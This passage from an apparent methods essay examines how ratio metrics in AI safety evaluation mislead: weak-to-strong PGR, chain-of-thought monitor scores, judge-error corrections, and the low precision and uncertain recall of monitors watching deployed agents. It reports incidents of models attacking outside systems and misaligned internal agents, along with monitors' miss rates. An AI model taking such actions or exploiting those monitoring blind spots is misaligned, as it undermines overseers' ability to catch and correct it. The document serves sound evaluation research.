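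The Excellent grade uses a fixed threshold, so it has no denominator that could vanish, but 264 prompts are too few to apply it reliably. A single violation in the plain-wording test gives a rate of 0.38%, so only a model with no violations can qualify. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, five times the 0.1% threshold, would produce no violations about 27% of the time.

Maple and colleagues measure the effect of the attacks by subtracting rather than dividing. Across all models, the violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points. For prompts about violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, which gives a gap of 15.11 points and a ratio of 10.7. But that baseline consists of three violating responses out of 192. If responses are independent, random variation in that count alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 3.5 to 33, while it would shift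 the gap by only about two points.

A plain difference also has a drawback, because hazards with a high baseline have less room to get worse, as Maple and colleagues point out. Sexual content, the only hazard with a negative gap, also had the highest baseline (20.31%, falling to 17.67% under attack). The paper reports both rates for each hazard, so readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

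The choice of prompts also kept the baseline away from zero. In a screening round with twelve models, a prompt qualified only if at least two models answered it unsafely. Because of this selection, 11.08% isn't an estimate of how often these models violate the standard on harmful prompts in general.

### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers take a weak model, let it label training data, and train a stronger model (the student) on those imperfect labels. They also train a copy of the stronger model on correct labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

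$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

A student no better than its weak teacher has a PGR of 0%, and a student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. PGR is meant to make results comparable between tasks, since a three-point gain is impressive if the gap was four points but poor if it was thirty.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used PGR to test a two-stage training method. The method first trains a student only on questions the weak model answered consistently. That student then answers the discarded questions, and its consistent answers are added to the training data for a second student. In an experiment with DeepSeek models on 500 mathematics questions, the weak model answered 11.4% correctly, the ceiling model 19.6% and the best student 21.8%. The best student's PGR was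 126.83%, which suggests imperfect labels worked better than correct ones.

The gap in the denominator is only 8.2 points. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points for the weak model and 1.8 for the ceiling, so the gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two errors are independent. The true gap could plausibly be from 3.7 to 12.7 points. The denominator's coefficient of variation is 0.28, nearly three times the limit in Cochran's rule.

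One more correct answer raises a student's accuracy by 0.2 points but its PGR by 2.4 points. If the errors in the three accuracies are independent, the best student's PGR has a standard error of 36 points, and Fieller's interval runs from 72% to 255%. The models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, which would narrow the interval somewhat. None of these figures include the variation from retraining the models. The result is consistent with the student beating the ceiling or falling well short of it.

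Shi and colleagues raise the problem of small gaps themselves, and they retested 13 students on the larger set of 5,000 questions.

| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 10.78 points |
| Standard error of the gap, if errors are independent | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| PGR of the student that did best on 500 questions | 127% | 107% |
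| Average PGR of the 13 students | 103% | 92% |
| Students with a PGR above 100% | 7 | 3 |

They conclude that 500 questions give a reliable PGR, and attribute the lower values on the larger set to the weak model's lower accuracy there. But the weak model's accuracy explains little of the drop. A student that exactly matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100% whatever the weak model's accuracy is. One student matched the ceiling on the 500 questions, and its PGR fell to 76% on the 5,000 because its accuracy dropped by two points while the ceiling rose by half a point.

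The 500-question set may well be enough to rank the students. All 13 share the same weak model and ceiling, so an error in the gap stretches or shrinks every PGR without changing the order. The student that came first on the small set came second on the large one. Testing the claim that students surpass the ceiling requires the larger set, and even 5,000 questions don't settle it, because the best-known student's PGR of 107% on that set has a rough interval of 92% to 122%. The original figure of 127% was also the highest of 20 configurations tried on the same 500 questions, and the highest of many noisy results is usually too high.

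The denominator also depends on which weak model the researchers choose. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same strong model with two weak teachers on a set of science questions. The ceiling was 93.4% with both teachers. GPT-2 reached 64.7%, leaving a gap of 28.7 points, while Qwen-1.8B reached 83.8%, leaving 9.6. Each additional point of student accuracy therefore adds 3.5 points of PGR with GPT-2 as the teacher and 10.4 with Qwen-1.8B. Their method gained 18.6 points over GPT-2 and 6.8 over Qwen-1.8B, but its PGR was higher with Qwen-1.8B (71% against 65%).

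Negative values can occur even when the denominator is not small. On a reading task with GPT-2 as the teacher, Lang and colleagues report a PGR of −10.76% for one earlier method. The gap was 25 points, and the student was 2.7 points less accurate than its teacher.

### When the gap is a single test item

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran weak-to-strong experiments with reward models, which score responses to provide a training signal for other models. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the dataset labels as better. With Qwen models and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the weak model reached 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%, averaged over three training runs. The gap of 0.08 percentage points corresponds to about one of the 1,222 test pairs.

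| Training method | Accuracy | Gain over the weak model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.79% | 0.82 points | 1,025% |
| Weak labels, with a bonus for confident predictions | 89.20% | 1.23 points | 1,537.5% |
| ANCHOR, the paper's own method | 90.18% | 2.21 points | 2,762.5% |
| SEAM, in which the strong model helps the weak one to label | 91.33% | 3.36 points | 4,200% |

The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about half a point for both the weak model and the ceiling, so the experiment can't establish which is better. If the ceiling had been 0.16 points lower (about two test pairs), SEAM's PGR would have been −4,200% with the same student.

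Le and colleagues report PGR only for comparison with earlier research, and warn that it can become extreme when the gap is small. Their main results are plain differences, which include the student's gain over the weak model on the dataset that supplied the training labels, its gain on datasets it never trained on, and that second gain minus any loss on the original dataset. The 4,200% figure does not reflect the SEAM student's results on two other safety datasets, where it was 8.49 and 2.67 points less accurate than its weak teacher.

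The choice matters even more for averages. The gap was below one point in four of the paper's twelve combinations of models and training data. Across all twelve, students trained on weak labels alone have an average PGR of 141%, which sounds as if they generally beat the ceiling, but dividing their total gain by the total gap gives 54%. Without the PKU-SafeRLHF result for Qwen, the average PGR falls to 61%.

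A plain gain can't fully replace PGR because it doesn't show how much room for improvement there was. The three accuracies do show this, and Le and colleagues report them with their variation between runs. When the ceiling is no better than the weak model, it's reasonable to conclude that the experiment has no gap to recover and that a different pair of models or a harder dataset would make a better test.

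### Scores for whether reasoning reveals a cue

The disclosure rates in the previous section counted every switch to a hinted answer as caused by the hint. Some newer research estimates how many of those answers the model would have given without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training models to reason in fewer words makes it harder to see what influenced them. It uses a score of this type from an earlier paper by Guan and colleagues.

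In one of their tests, the model answers a medical question with and without an added cue, such as a sentence stating that most colleagues believe a certain wrong option is correct. A monitor reads only the reasoning and flags it if the cue appears to have influenced the answer. Write *p*₁ for the share of runs that give the cued answer when the cue is present, *p*₀ for the share when it is absent, and *f* for the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. The cue accounts for at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the cued answers, and a good monitor should flag at least that many:

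$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1}\right).$$

Two invented cases show how the score behaves:

| | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cued answers with the cue | 40% | 80% |
| Cued answers without the cue | 38% | 40% |
| Share of cued answers due to the cue | 5% | 50% |
| Cued answers flagged | 5% | 45% |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The monitor flags nine times as large a share of answers in the strong case as in the weak case but gets a lower score, which is defensible because it had far more to find. But the perfect score in the weak case depends on a difference of two percentage points. If the model had given the cued answer in 36% rather than 38% of runs without the cue, the share due to the cue would have been 10% and the score would have dropped to 0.5.

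The cap at 1 hides this instability. Whenever chance makes the cue's effect look too small, the score stops at 1 instead of rising to an absurd value that would alert the reader. The cap also hides real differences, because flag rates of 5% and 90% both score 1.0 for the weak cue. Nobody can tell which answers the cue changed, so the score doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the right ones. A monitor that flags one answer in twenty at random would also score 1.0 with average rates like these.

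The cue's effect depends on the model, so it changes with training. In one case, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training for shorter reasoning increased a cue's effect from 25 to 39 percentage points. If the model still gives the cued answer equally often when the cue is absent, a stronger effect raises the monitor flag rate required for a given score. The model's score can then fall even though its reasoning mentions the cue as often as before.

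*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models often ignore hints, which makes hint-based tests less informative. When hints have less effect, any ratio that divides by that effect has a smaller denominator. The paper instead looks for influences that still work on current models, such as a promise to donate to a good cause if the model's estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes exceeds a threshold. It measures the bias in the estimates separately from whether the reasoning mentions that bias, so neither result has to be divided by the other.

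### Undefined rates

The disclosure score is undefined when the cue has no effect, because the denominator is zero, and meaningless when the measured effect is negative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues leave questions with either result out of the average. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) does the same in its study of models that pass each token through the same layers several times.

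Excluding questions is only as reliable as the measurement used to choose which ones to drop. Wang and colleagues run each question four times with the cue and four times without. If the model has a 50% chance of picking the cued answer in either condition, the cue has no effect, but the model will still pick that answer more often with the cue than without it in 36% of such tests, by chance. In those cases, the question enters the average with an apparent effect of at least 25 percentage points, and the monitor's score drops if it fails to flag an influence that doesn't exist.

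To reduce this problem, Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a random 60% of each question's runs to decide whether it is eligible and calculate its score from the other 40%. This way, chance results that make a question eligible don't also affect its score. The measured effect can still be zero or negative in the runs used for scoring, so the analyst also needs a rule for that case.

Excluding questions also makes models harder to compare, because each model responds to different cues. When Wang and colleagues compare one model run with three different numbers of passes through its layers, they keep only the questions where the cue had a positive effect at all three. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had no eligible questions left for one combination of model, training method and cue, so they left that result blank, which is more informative than a number would be.

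Their full score also penalises false alarms, and there they follow a different convention. They multiply the disclosure score by

$$\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{no cue}} \times \text{TNR}_{\text{cue}}},$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The second of these rates covers runs where the cue was present but the model gave some other answer. If a cue is so strong that the model always follows it, there are no such runs and the rate is 0/0. Lewis-Lim and colleagues count it as 1, so that the other rate determines the result.

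Setting the missing rate to 1 is slightly generous. Suppose the disclosure score is 0.8 and the monitor correctly leaves 64% of uncued runs unflagged. The full score is then 0.8 × √0.64 = 0.64. If the missing rate equalled the measured one instead, the full score would be 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51.

A larger effect appears when a convention applies to whole questions. Take ten questions, where the cue works on four and the monitor scores 0.5 on each of those:

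| Rule for the six undefined questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.5 |
| Count as 1 | 0.8 |
| Count as 0 | 0.2 |

Counting a question as 1 when the cue has no influence treats the model as having nothing to disclose, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how often hidden influences occur. Leaving these questions out is better for judging the reasoning itself, because they contain no evidence about disclosure. Under either rule, readers need the number of eligible questions to see how much the choice matters.

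*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "G-Mean²" for a monitor of written reasoning, but defines it as the true positive rate times a single true negative rate, without the adjustment for the cue's effect. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero on this metric, whereas its precision is undefined. If the test set has no positive cases or no negative cases, however, one of the two rates is undefined.

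### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The first section's formula for the attack success rate that a judge reports follows from counting. Of *N* responses, α*N* are true successes, and the judge marks a share TPR of them as successes. It also wrongly marks a share FPR of the other (1 − α)*N*. Dividing the total by *N* gives

$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

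Solving for α gives the corrected rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which was proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge catches 90% of successes but also marks 10% of failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 18% when the true rate is 10%. The formula corrects the 18% to 10%.

The denominator is the judge's TPR minus its FPR, so it is close to zero when the judge is hardly better than guessing. For a judge with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the expected observed rate is 46% when the true rate is 10%. A chance rise to 48% would give a corrected rate of 30%, and a chance fall to 44% would give −10%. With 400 responses, the corrected rate has a standard error of 25 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the better judge. When TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts carry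 no information about the true rate, so no correction can recover it.

These standard errors assume that the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's. By the delta method, the full variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\text{observed}) + \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(\text{TPR}) + (1-\alpha)^2\,\text{Var}(\text{FPR})}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

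When the true rate α is low, the TPR term is close to zero and the FPR term has nearly its full weight, so a tester who expects few successes should label mostly harmless responses.

When attacks rarely succeed, even a good judge's false positives can make up most of the measured success rate. Suppose attacks truly succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1.5%. The measured rate will be about 1.9%, and 77% of the recorded successes will be false. The correction works only if the tester knows the FPR very precisely. If the tester estimates it from 200 labelled harmless responses, an FPR of 1.5% means the judge wrongly marked three as successful attacks. The corrected rate is then 0.5%, but it would be 1.1% with two errors and −0.1% with four.

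The tester would need about 15,000 labelled harmless responses to bring the standard error of the FPR down to a tenth of a percentage point. It usually takes less work for people to read every response that the judge marked, as human reviewers largely did in the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study. They would have about 19 responses to read in a test of 1,000 at this rate. Their review removes the false positives, so the only remaining errors are the successes that the judge missed.

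Testers often replace a negative corrected rate with zero, since a rate can't be negative. Readers then can't distinguish the reported zero from a finding of perfect safety. A clearly negative value is useful because it shows that the judge's error rates in the test differ from those in the labelled sample.

The MLCommons benchmark provides a striking case. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of violating responses and wrongly marked 37.9% of safe ones, so its TPR is 83.6% and TPR − FPR is 45.7 points. They don't apply the correction to their results, and it would fail if they did:

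| | Observed violation rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 11.08% | −59% |
| Under attack | 18.65% | −42% |

Chance can't explain values this far below zero. If the judge had wrongly marked 37.9% of safe responses in the benchmark itself, the measured violation rate would have been at least 37.9% even for models that never violated anything. The judge's false positive rate on the plain prompts can't have been much above 11%.

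The labelled responses came from only 15 prompts, all combined with jailbreaks, and Maple and colleagues say such responses are especially hard to judge. The benchmark probably contained more clear refusals, which are easy to judge. One reviewer also labelled most of the sample alone, so the measured error rates include that person's mistakes.

Software can automate the correction, but the tester still has to choose a representative sample. Arawjo's evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels. If a tester supplied only 15, all for harmless responses, and the judge marked none of those responses as a success, the Wilson interval for the judge's false positive rate would still extend to 20%. An interval that wide is useless when the observed rate is 2%, though it may be acceptable when the rate is 50%.

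Comparing two conditions removes some of the judge's errors without any correction. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both conditions, the FPR cancels and the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it is too small but has the right sign. In a PGR this factor also cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But the judge may well be less accurate on jailbroken responses. If it wrongly marked as violations 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 12% of safe responses to jailbreak prompts, the violation rate of a model that never violated anything would appear to rise by seven points under attack, which is close to the benchmark's overall gap of 7.57.

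The MLCommons grades compare each model's violation rate with that of a reference system. Maple and colleagues intended this comparison to remove part of the error that all models share. Dividing by the reference rate does remove the effect of missed violations if the judge misses the same share for every model, but false positives don't cancel and they push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 1% of its responses and another model in 6%, and the judge catches 84% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. The judge reports violation rates of 10.7% and 14.4%, a ratio of 1.3. The second model is therefore graded Good, although its true ratio is 6 and it should be graded Poor.

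## Deployed monitors and rare misbehaviour

When attacks rarely work, a judge's false positives can outnumber the true successes. A monitor that watches real users or working agents can likewise raise more false alarms than true ones, because almost everything it reads is harmless. Testers decide how many harmful cases go into a benchmark, but in deployment nobody knows in advance which cases are harmful.

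### Precision at a low base rate

The formula for precision in the first section comes from counting alarms. If a monitor checks *N* interactions, of which a share π is harmful, it raises recall × π*N* correct alarms and FPR × (1 − π)*N* false ones. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so *N* cancels and checking more traffic doesn't change the expected precision.

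Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens a million interactions, 10 of which are harmful. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. Reviewers read about 112 alarms for each harmful interaction they find.

Even perfect recall would raise precision only slightly, to 1.0%, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, less than a hundredth of its present value.

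On a balanced test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, the same monitor raises about 450 correct alarms and, on average, 0.5 false alarms, for a precision of 99.9%. That precision holds when half of all interactions are harmful.

A balanced set of this size also can't measure the false positive rate well enough to predict precision in deployment. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance of seeing no false alarms in 500 harmless cases. By the rule of three, a result of 0 of 500 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.6%, and at that upper limit, precision in the million interactions would be 0.15%. Developers can get a better estimate by measuring recall on harmful cases and the false positive rate on a far larger sample of ordinary traffic, then calculating precision for several plausible base rates.

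Axelsson (2000) gave an early statement of the problem in a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its precision is 66% at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. At the lower false positive rate, cutting recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%.

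Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The share of *unflagged* records that are harmless is uninformative because it is close to 100% for any detector. In Axelsson's example, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

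Some evaluations report balanced accuracy instead of precision. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used it to score eight monitors that looked for errors in 237 written physics solutions, 107 of which contained an error. Its expected value doesn't depend on the base rate, so it suits a near-balanced set like this one. But it gives both kinds of error equal weight, which can hide a large number of false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. The monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% scores just under 95%. A monitor with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 10% scores 95%, but it would raise about 100,000 false alarms in a million interactions.

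### Few alarms and few known harms

A developer can raise precision by making the alarm threshold stricter. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 5 in a million and recall to 40%. The million interactions now produce 4 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 44%. But the new estimate is based on only nine alarms, and its Wilson interval is 19% to 73%. The old interval, based on 1,009 alarms, was 0.5% to 1.7%. A still stricter threshold may produce no alarms, which would leave precision undefined.

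Recall divides by the number of harmful cases, which is ten at any threshold. Even if all ten are known, a recall of 9 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. Usually they aren't all known, because reviewers read only the alarms. They confirm the nine harmful cases that the monitor flagged, and the tenth stays unlabelled among 998,991 other unflagged cases. Recall calculated from the labelled cases alone is then 9 out of 9, and it would be 100% for any monitor with at least one correct alarm.

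The mix of harmful cases in the denominator also matters. Of the 107 flawed solutions in the physics study, 83 ended in a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer despite flawed reasoning. Giving the monitors the certified correct answer raised recall by 30 percentage points on the 83 wrong-answer cases. On the 24 right-answer cases, it changed recall by −8 points (interval −20 to +3). Yeadon and colleagues regard those 24 as the important group, because the result looks acceptable and only the reasoning shows a fault. If such cases are more common in deployment than in the test, the pooled recall from the test will overstate recall in deployment.

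Refusal rates in live traffic have the same problem. To claim that a model refused 95% of harmful prompts, developers need to know how many harmful prompts there were, including those it answered without anyone noticing. They could count only the prompts the monitor flags, but most of those are harmless. If the model refuses 8 of the 9 harmful prompts among the 1,009 flagged, and needlessly refuses 30 of the 1,000 harmless ones, its refusal rate on flagged prompts is 38/1,009, or 3.8%, although it refused 89% of the harmful prompts in that set. If the monitor's false positive rate fell to 0.01% and nothing else changed, including the model, the figure would rise to about 10%.

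### Counts that developers have published

Anthropic has published several sets of counts. Its August 2026 risk report, which the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises, covers contractors' use of its models. Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents (2026) describes a search of the company's test and training transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers monitoring of agents working inside the company, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) covers a classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions.

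| Material examined | Volume | Flagged | Upheld on review | Missing denominators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' exchanges, for biological misuse | About 133 million exchanges | 62 transcripts, leaving out red-team work | 0 | Total transcripts; all harmful cases |
| Test and training transcripts, for attacks on outside systems | About 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million at the first stage | 4 incidents, all known already | Transcripts flagged at the second stage; all harmful cases |
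| Work of internal agents | Not given with the rates | 1.2% | Not given; people read about 50 cases a week | Total volume; confirmed alarms; all harmful cases |
| Tool calls in Claude Code | 10,000 | 0.4%, or about 40 | Anthropic counts these as false alarms | Dangerous calls in the same traffic |

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that normally block biological misuse, because of a mistake. The same setting also stopped flags from being logged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), so nobody can recover the original number of flags. Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check the retained conversations. None of the 62 flagged transcripts showed concerning misuse.

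With 0 of 62 flags upheld, the interval for precision goes up to about 6%, and recall is 0/0. The clean result is more reassuring the more often Sonnet 5 would flag a harmful transcript. If it flags each one independently with 50% probability, five or more harmful transcripts would have produced at least one correct flag more than 95% of the time. If the probability is 10%, the search rules out only totals of 29 or more harmful transcripts at the same confidence level. Readers would therefore learn more from a measured recall for the rescan than from the very large number of exchanges.

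Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for attacks on outside systems and reported three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 1.9% of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

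Finding 4 of 4 known incidents gives an interval for recall of 51% to 100%. Even that is optimistic, because the investigators knew what these incidents looked like before they searched. Four in 481 million is also not an incident rate for risky work, since the search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic what period, models and types of evaluation the original 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, readers can't tell what population a rate calculated from those runs would describe.

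For the internal agents, the 1.2% is the share of monitored traffic that one monitor flagged. Precision also equals π × recall divided by the share flagged, and recall cannot exceed 1, so precision is at most π divided by the share flagged. If 1 in 10,000 items were truly misaligned, the precision of these initial flags could not exceed 0.8%. Further automated filters then remove common kinds of false alarm, and researchers read about 50 cases each week. It would be useful to publish the share of those cases that they uphold.

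Some recall tests for these monitors use only a few transcripts. After Anthropic switched to a monitor that reasons before it answers, detections rose from 4 to 5 on a set of five transcripts and fell from 6 to 5 on a set of seven. The 95% confidence interval for recall at 5 of 7 is 36% to 92%, so neither change shows whether the switch improved or reduced recall.

The Claude Code figures show why it is hard to collect enough dangerous actions for the denominator of recall. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions (interval about 9% to 30%) and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (about 4% to 7%). Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and explains that the first set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. Employees had denied these actions or someone had flagged them afterwards,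 so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The classifier's precision is unknown because the 10,000 ordinary calls and the 52 dangerous ones come from separate collections, so their ratio does not show how common dangerous calls are in deployment. If 1 in 1,000 calls that reach the classifier is dangerous, about 17% of its blocks are correct, and if only 1 in 10,000 is, that share falls to about 2%.

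A controlled study can fix the number of dangerous actions in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions one with 1,053 paid testers. According to a blog post by Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The interval for the classifier is narrow (87% to 91%), but it applies to the commands the researchers chose. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested the classifier on tasks where the scope or risk of the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. It found a miss rate well above 17% across 253 actions that changed something on the system. These results can all be right, since each rate is calculated over a different set of dangerous actions.

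OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar work without giving counts. It reports that the company replayed "a small set" of situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were all low-severity. As OpenAI notes, the model doesn't necessarily misbehave again in a replay, so the number of situations replayed would not be the denominator. Readers would need the number of replays in which the model misbehaved and how many of those the safeguards caught.

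### Labelling a sample of unflagged cases

Estimating recall in real traffic requires looking for harm in the cases the monitor did not flag. The simplest way is to label a random sample of these cases, find the share that is harmful and multiply it by the total number of unflagged cases.

In the million interactions above, the monitor missed one harmful case among the 998,991 interactions it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these has about one chance in a thousand of including that case. If the sample misses it, estimated recall is 9/9, or 100%. If the sample includes it, it counts as about 999 misses, and estimated recall is 9/1,008, or 0.9%. True recall is 90%, which this procedure can never produce. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the recall calculated from it averages 99.9%.

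Labelling more interactions reduces the uncertainty only slowly. To rule out ten or more missed cases with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 259,000 interactions and find no misbehaviour.

Stratified sampling uses the monitor's scores to direct the work:

1. Sort the unflagged interactions into groups by score.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, at a higher rate where scores are high and misses are more likely.
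3. Label the sampled cases without showing reviewers the scores.
4. Give each case a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. A case from a group sampled at 1 in 100 counts as 100.
5. Add up the weights of the harmful cases to estimate the number of misses, and divide the correct alarms by correct alarms plus misses.

The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimated number of misses is unbiased whichever groups and sampling rates the tester chooses. In the following invented example, reviewers read all 1,000 alarms and 900 cases from each unflagged group.

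| Group | Interactions | Labelled | Weight | Harmful cases found | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| No alarm, high score | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| No alarm, middling score | 90,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No alarm, low score | 900,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,700 | | 83 | 1,100 |

Estimated recall is 80/1,100, or 7%. Without the one harmful case found in the low-score group, it would be 80/100, or 80%. That case accounts for 98% of the estimated 1,020 misses, a figure with a standard error of about 1,000. The exact interval for the low-score group runs from about 25 to 5,600 harmful cases, which puts recall between 1% and 64% if the other groups' estimates are right.

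Discarding the case as a fluke would be a mistake. Even if the reviewers had found nothing in the low-score group, the rule of three would still have given an upper bound of 3,000 harmful cases there. Recall could then have been below 3%, so the 80% figure would have looked far more reliable than it was.

Some testers cap large weights to steady the estimate. A cap of 100 gives an estimated 120 misses and a recall of 40%, but that figure depends largely on the cap chosen. Labelling more of the low-score group is better, because each additional label lowers the weight. With 9,000 labels, each case found would count as 100.

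Before spending money on that, it's worth having a second person read the case. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless interactions as harmful will produce, on average, about 0.9 spurious misses in the low-score group, which adds about 900 to the estimate. At this base rate, the human labels need a lower false positive rate than most monitors have.

Anthropic already monitors its internal agents at several sampling rates, which could serve as strata. In April 2026, the monitor that reads both prompts and responses covered 25% of action calls from the most common agent programs, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. If each item could have been selected through only one of these samples, the weights would be the inverses of the sampling rates, or 4, 500 and 5,000.

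The real weights are harder to work out, because the monitor also read everything that another monitor had flagged, and one agent run can contain many calls. If a run has 100 calls and each has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one, so the run's weight is 5.5 instead of 500. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that offline monitoring has since expanded to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

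### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

Developers can also estimate how often a model will do something harmful by running it themselves. Plain sampling requires many responses here too. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliably measuring a 1-in-100,000 event takes about a million responses. That sample would contain about ten occurrences and leave a relative error of roughly 32%. Much rarer events still matter at scale. With 2.5 billion messages a day, the volume reported for ChatGPT, a one-in-a-million response would occur 2,500 times a day.

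Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses more of the computation on responses that seem to be heading towards the event. It starts many responses to a single prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1. At set points it pauses, groups the partial responses by a signal from inside the model, and gives each group about the same number of places. It fills each group's places by drawing from that group's partial responses at random in proportion to their weights, so it may copy some and drop others. It then splits the group's total weight equally among its places. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that meet the condition.

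Suppose 100 responses have a weight of 0.01 each. After two sentences, 98 look ordinary and 2 look suspicious. The method resamples each group to 50 responses, so each ordinary response has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the 50 suspicious responses end up harmful and no ordinary one does, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Plain sampling would have included only two suspicious responses and most likely found no harmful ones.

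Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, and that a more informative signal reduces its variance. A poor signal causes the same problem as in the stratified sample. If one ordinary-looking response in the example turned out to be harmful, it would add 1.96 percentage points to the estimate, raising it from 0.2% to about 2.2%.

The method needs access to the model's internals. It also needs an automated score for harm, and that score's false positives affect the estimate. The method gives the probability for one fixed prompt, so a rate for live traffic would require many prompts, weighted by how often users send similar ones.

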